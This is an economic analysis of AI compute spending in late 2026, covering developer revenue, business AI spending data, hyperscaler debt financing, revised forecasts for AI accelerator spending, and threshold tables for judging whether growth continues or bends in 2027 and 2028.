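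The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI developers added $35 billion of annualised recurring revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third. It expects them to add only $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). If revenue had been growing 3x a year, the third-quarter addition would have been about $46 billion. Anthropic's accounts also show smaller additions, with quarterly revenue rising by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

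Ramp, an American corporate card provider, tracks its business customers' AI spending each month. In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* warned that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend". Growth in spending on tokens, the small units of text by which AI developers charge, fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September. Both figures come from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch report, so they are less reliable than Ramp's own.

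Ramp economist Kharazian (2026) reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October (*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*) and 0.6% in November (*Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Spending would have to grow 9.6% a month to triple in a year.

Quarterly accounts can hide a stall. If spending jumped in July and then stayed flat, the third quarter would show strong growth over the second, and the stall would appear only in the fourth.

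Lower prices explain much of the stall. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 41% between March and early September, and another 21% in the month to October. If spending on tokens rose in line with total AI spending that month, businesses used about 29% more tokens than the month before, so they were clearly not losing interest in AI. Whether developers need more chips to serve them depends on how quickly the cost of producing each token falls.

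Ramp's data have other weaknesses as a guide to developers' revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. A change of plan at a few of these firms can move the total. Thanksgiving also reduced spending in November. Customers also switch between developers, so the total matters more than either company's figure. In November, spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% while spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%.

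Kharazian also finds that spending growth slows as customers gain experience. A typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, but the monthly rate falls to 6.8% by month eighteen. Even the lower rate would more than double spending in a year, so slower growth among experienced customers cannot explain the whole stall.

New uses could restart growth. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, though their spending has fallen from its summer peak. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. But support teams can often use cheaper models, so they may generate less revenue for AI companies than programmers did.

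Software agents that work without supervision would be a much larger source of demand, because they could run day and night. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that business use of AI still follows the working week. Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. A rising weekend share would be one of the earliest signs that demand was accelerating again.

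### Financing terms

Bond investors became more cautious in the summer of 2026. JPMorgan found that the premium some hyperscalers paid over government bond yields rose by about 0.15 percentage points after the market absorbed some $75 billion of extra supply in June and July. Part of the increase had reversed by early August, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). The increase would add less than $500 million a year in interest on the $317 billion of bonds that JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to issue in 2026, far too little to change their plans.

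The amount investors will lend matters more than the interest rate. In August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, and it described the weakness in their bonds as an orderly repricing (*Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026)). By November its strategists thought the debt market was approaching its capacity. They expected $450 billion of high-grade bonds for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026). If issuance kept growing at that rate of 22% a year, the $1.7 trillion of capacity would last until about the end of 2029. If it doubled every year after 2027, the capacity would run out early in 2029.

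Weaker borrowers will probably feel a slowdown first. After S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating, the company's bonds were trading at spreads close to those of junk bonds. A clearer warning would be a company such as Microsoft or Alphabet postponing a bond sale for lack of buyers.

Heavy borrowing does not prove that growth will last. Companies that expect worse terms may borrow early, so borrowing could peak just before a slowdown. Borrowed money also takes time to become computing capacity. JPMorgan expects most of the funds raised in 2027 to pay for construction in 2028.

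### Orders, construction and deliveries

Order books are still very large. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has about $132.5 billion (Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026)). JPMorgan puts the hyperscalers' combined backlog above $1.5 trillion (中财网's *摩根大通：AI超级周期依然完好 回调只是成长阵痛* (2026)).

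Adding up companies' order backlogs overstates demand. When OpenAI orders computing from Oracle and Oracle orders chips to supply it, the same demand appears in the backlogs of both Oracle and its chip supplier. A backlog is also worth only what customers can pay. SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI may struggle to meet its obligations by 2028 unless its business improves, and might then sell computing capacity instead of buying it. It says a much stronger model could reverse that outlook.

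A few buyers have already hinted at restraint. Alibaba indicated that it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent has begun weighing the returns on its AI spending for 2028, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). Neither company has announced a cancelled order.

Announced data centres are a poor measure of construction. More than a terawatt of projects is waiting in the US queue for large grid connections, about twice as much as in December 2025, and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority highly speculative. Many have no financing, grid study or equipment on order. Counting them as planned capacity overstates growth, and counting them as delayed when they aren't built understates it. Satellite images of building work avoid both errors.

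Chip deliveries can dip for reasons unrelated to demand. Nvidia's next server system, Kyber NVL144, has slipped to 2028 because of problems manufacturing its circuit boards (The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*). The delay could weaken deliveries for a few quarters, even if customers wanted more chips than ever.

Revenue from chips can also rise much faster than the number of chips. Worldwide semiconductor revenue will nearly double in 2026, to about $1.51 trillion, according to an industry forecast cited by SiliconANGLE. Factories cannot expand that fast, so higher prices and a shift to more valuable chips must explain much of the increase.

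Compute bills are a later signal but are more closely related to training. A halving of Anthropic's growth rate could show up in its quarterly accounts in about a year, although costly short-term contracts can inflate a single quarter's figures. The cost of finished training runs is the most direct measure, but it is currently the least useful because so few estimates are public.

### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast twice

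The most detailed case for a coming bend is SemiAnalysis's forecast of spending on AI accelerator chips. On 13 November it made large cuts to a forecast that was only eleven days old. The figures are from 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, and from EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026):

| Year | Forecast spending | Growth on previous year | Change from earlier forecast |
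|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | not given | almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | −40% |

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons. Developers were adding revenue more slowly, and lenders and shareholders had become more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects without a hyperscaler as the customer. The outcome of the US midterm elections also delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. SemiAnalysis gave more weight to revenue and financing than to the delay. It was still more optimistic than most analysts about developers' revenue, but reasoned that project funding depends on the market's expectations rather than its own.

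Hyperscaler capex has been growing 1.7x a year. The earlier forecast implied growth of about 1.4x a year from 2026 to 2030, and the revision lowers this to 1.24x. Both versions therefore include a slowdown, but the revision's is sharper.

Lower prices account for much of the cut. SemiAnalysis expects memory to become cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. The total area of silicon in AI accelerators would still grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, so spending per unit of area would fall by about a third each year. Chip designs will also improve, so computing power could grow faster than the area. If this forecast is right, growth in spending will slow much more than growth in computing power.

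Nvidia accounts for most of the reduction. SemiAnalysis lowered its estimate of the company's data-centre computing revenue by 22% for 2027 and 66% for 2030, partly because many of Nvidia's customers are smaller cloud companies with riskier funding. It did not change its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip shipments. A slowdown in Nvidia's sales could therefore overstate the slowdown in the whole market.

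In December SemiAnalysis cut its 2028 forecast again, to $590 billion. 金融界 reports that SemiAnalysis now expects the world outside China to add 38 gigawatts of AI capacity that year, down from 50.5. Nearly half of the cut comes from OpenAI, while the forecast for Anthropic is unchanged. Meta may be planning to reduce its capex in 2028 by almost 40%.

The new figure is 19% below SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, which 金融界 gives as $726 billion, so spending would fall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the November forecast for 2027 was $627 billion, which would make the fall only 6%. SemiAnalysis may have moved some spending forward or changed what it counts.

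Within about five weeks, SemiAnalysis cut its 2028 forecast from more than $1 trillion to $590 billion. A forecast that changes this much is a weak guide to 2028. The reasons for the cut, falling revenue additions and reluctant lenders, are better evidence because they are specific in a way that earlier forecasts of a slowdown were not.

### Other forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most forecasters expect strong growth in 2027, and several expect very little in 2028. TrendForce's figures are from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and UBS's are from Read, in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Bank of America's is from Mark (2026), in *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance*, and the rest are from 央广网 and 中财网:

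| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, December | hyperscaler capex | about $1.7 trillion | no figure |
| TrendForce, October | capex of nine American and Chinese cloud companies | over $1.5 trillion, +60% | no figure |
| JPMorgan, November | AI capex | $1.4 trillion, almost double | quarterly growth close to zero |
| Goldman Sachs | hyperscaler capex | $1.2 trillion, +50% | no figure |
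| UBS, July | hyperscaler capex | about $840 billion, +25% | about $890 billion, +6% |
| Entext | hyperscaler capex | about +25% | no figure |
| Morgan Stanley | cloud companies' capex | no figure | +12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | no figure | about −10% |
| Bank of America, October | data-centre spending | no figure | $2.1 trillion |

The dollar amounts are not directly comparable because forecasters count different companies and kinds of spending. This probably explains some of the gap between JPMorgan's two figures for 2027. The growth rates are easier to compare, and for 2027 they range from 25% to almost 100%.

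The low end of that range already looks doubtful. UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion in 2026, but by October the four largest planned to spend up to $740 billion. A year in advance, analysts also badly underestimated 2026 spending, so the forecasts of 50% or more for 2027 deserve more weight.

In its longer-term projection, JPMorgan expects companies to build 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027 alone. If the two figures cover the same spending, JPMorgan expects annual spending from 2028 to 2031 to average no more than in 2027.

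Not every forecaster expects a plateau. Bank of America forecasts spending of $2.1 trillion in 2028, more than double the present level. 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026) reports that economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect growth in AI investment to slow to a normal pace in 2027 without collapsing. The forecasts for 2028 may prove too low, as those for 2026 did.

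### Sold-out capacity and the price test

Companies that rent out computing describe a shortage. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November, "We are largely sold out through 2027." Thoelcke reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Both companies want investors to believe that demand is strong, but their revenue supports the claim. CoreWeave's rose 168% in a year, and Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121%.

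Spending plans also point to continued growth. The largest hyperscalers raised their 2026 plans during the year, and TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%. JPMorgan argued in a December report that the real constraint is how fast companies can build.

Growth slows both when suppliers can't keep up and when customers stop wanting more, and prices help to tell these cases apart:

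| | Chip rents rise | Chip rents fall |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in deliveries holds up | demand is outrunning supply | supply is catching up |
| Growth in deliveries slows | a supply limit | weak demand |

In late 2026, rents were rising and deliveries were growing fast, so the test showed strong demand. SemiAnalysis's November forecast for 2028 fits the case of supply catching up, because it combines cheaper components with fast growth in silicon area. Its December forecast is closer to the case of weak demand, with a surplus of computing that could push down rents and lead SpaceX and other large buyers to cut back.

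Cottier and colleagues estimate that a chip normally loses about 28% of its value in its first year. At that rate, the H100's October rent of $2.74 an hour would fall to about $2 in a year even if demand stayed healthy. A fall in rent would therefore suggest weak demand only if it were larger than this and deliveries also slowed.

Prices in new short-term deals are the most useful for this test, because prices in long contracts reflect what customers expected when they signed, which may have been years ago.

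Token prices fell while chip rents rose, which puts pressure on developers' margins. If a developer pays 30% more for a chip-hour and charges 41% less per token, each chip-hour has to produce 2.2 times as many tokens to keep the same margin. Better software and models may make this possible. If they don't, developers will eventually be unable to pay the higher rents, and weaker demand will end the chip shortage.

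### A pause or a lasting bend

A pause usually has a temporary cause, such as a late product or a delayed permit. In late 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because its data centres were not ready. *What if the data centres are real* (Golding, 2025) stressed that the company was short of supply but had plenty of demand. A year later its revenue had grown 168% and it was raising its forecast, so the setback had been a pause. The delay of 5.8 gigawatts in the United States could also be a pause if the projects open later and new ones follow at the old rate.

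It takes time to tell a pause from a lasting slowdown in spending figures. Suppose spending has been growing 3.5x a year. If it stops growing for six months and then resumes its old rate, it stays below the old trend by a factor of 1.9. If growth instead falls permanently to 1.9x a year, spending is below the trend by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.4 after two. The level of spending is almost the same in both cases after a year, so even perfect data on that level would not separate them until well into the second year.

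Quarterly growth rates can distinguish a slowdown from a pause sooner, because growth returns to its old rate after a pause. For the stall in business AI spending, growth in the first months of 2027 therefore matters more than November's figure. A return to about 10% a month would suggest that the autumn stall was a pause caused by price cuts and holidays.

### A shift away from training

Spending on the largest runs can slow while the other quantities in the table keep growing, because a developer can give research a smaller share of its compute or split its research compute among more, smaller runs.

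A regular breakdown of compute use, as Anthropic has proposed, would show directly whether research's share was shrinking. Without one, fast growth in token use combined with full data centres would suggest that chips were being moved from training to serving customers. A general fall in spending would probably come with idle chips and lower chip rental prices.

### Thresholds for the end of 2027 and 2028

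These thresholds are judgements, based on the growth rates and starting levels of late 2026. Results between the two values would favour neither hypothesis:

| Measure | 2027: exponential | 2027: bend | 2028: exponential | 2028: bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New annualised revenue of AI developers, fourth quarter | above $100 billion | below $55 billion | above $260 billion | below $80 billion |
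| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | above $1.2 trillion | below $960 billion | above $1.9 trillion | below $1.25 trillion |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, growth in the year | above 2.2x | below 1.7x | above 2.2x | below 1.7x |
| Anthropic's compute bill, third quarter | above $30 billion | below $20 billion | above $90 billion | below $40 billion |
| Costliest known training run | above $6 billion | below $4 billion | above $11 billion | below $10 billion |

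Revenue would have to grow 2.5x a year from the third quarter of 2026 to reach the exponential threshold, while the bend threshold corresponds to growth of 1.5x. These rates are 1.6x and 1.3x for capex, and 3x and 2x for Anthropic's bill. If chip sales grew less than 1.7x a year, spending on chips would have almost stopped rising, because price-performance has been improving only a little more slowly than that.

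In the revenue row, continued exponential growth at 2.5x a year would require developers to add about $760 billion of annualised revenue in 2028 alone. They could miss that and still raise compute spending for a while with investors' money, so this row should count for less than the compute bill.

The values for the largest run assume that costs grow from Grok 4's level by between 2.4x and 3.5x a year if the trend continues, and that growth slows to 1.9x a year from December 2026 if it bends. The two ranges overlap until the end of 2028, so the thresholds are close together. A low record cost should count as evidence of a bend only if several leading developers have disclosed enough to estimate their costs.

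Good results in 2027 would not rule out a bend in 2028. If Goldman Sachs is right about 2027 and Morgan Stanley is right about 2028, capex would reach the exponential threshold of $1.2 trillion in 2027 but rise to only about $1.3 trillion in 2028, just above the level that favours a bend. If revenue and capex both fell below their bend thresholds in 2027 while Anthropic's bill stayed above $30 billion, the most likely explanation would be a slowdown that had not yet affected developers' bills.
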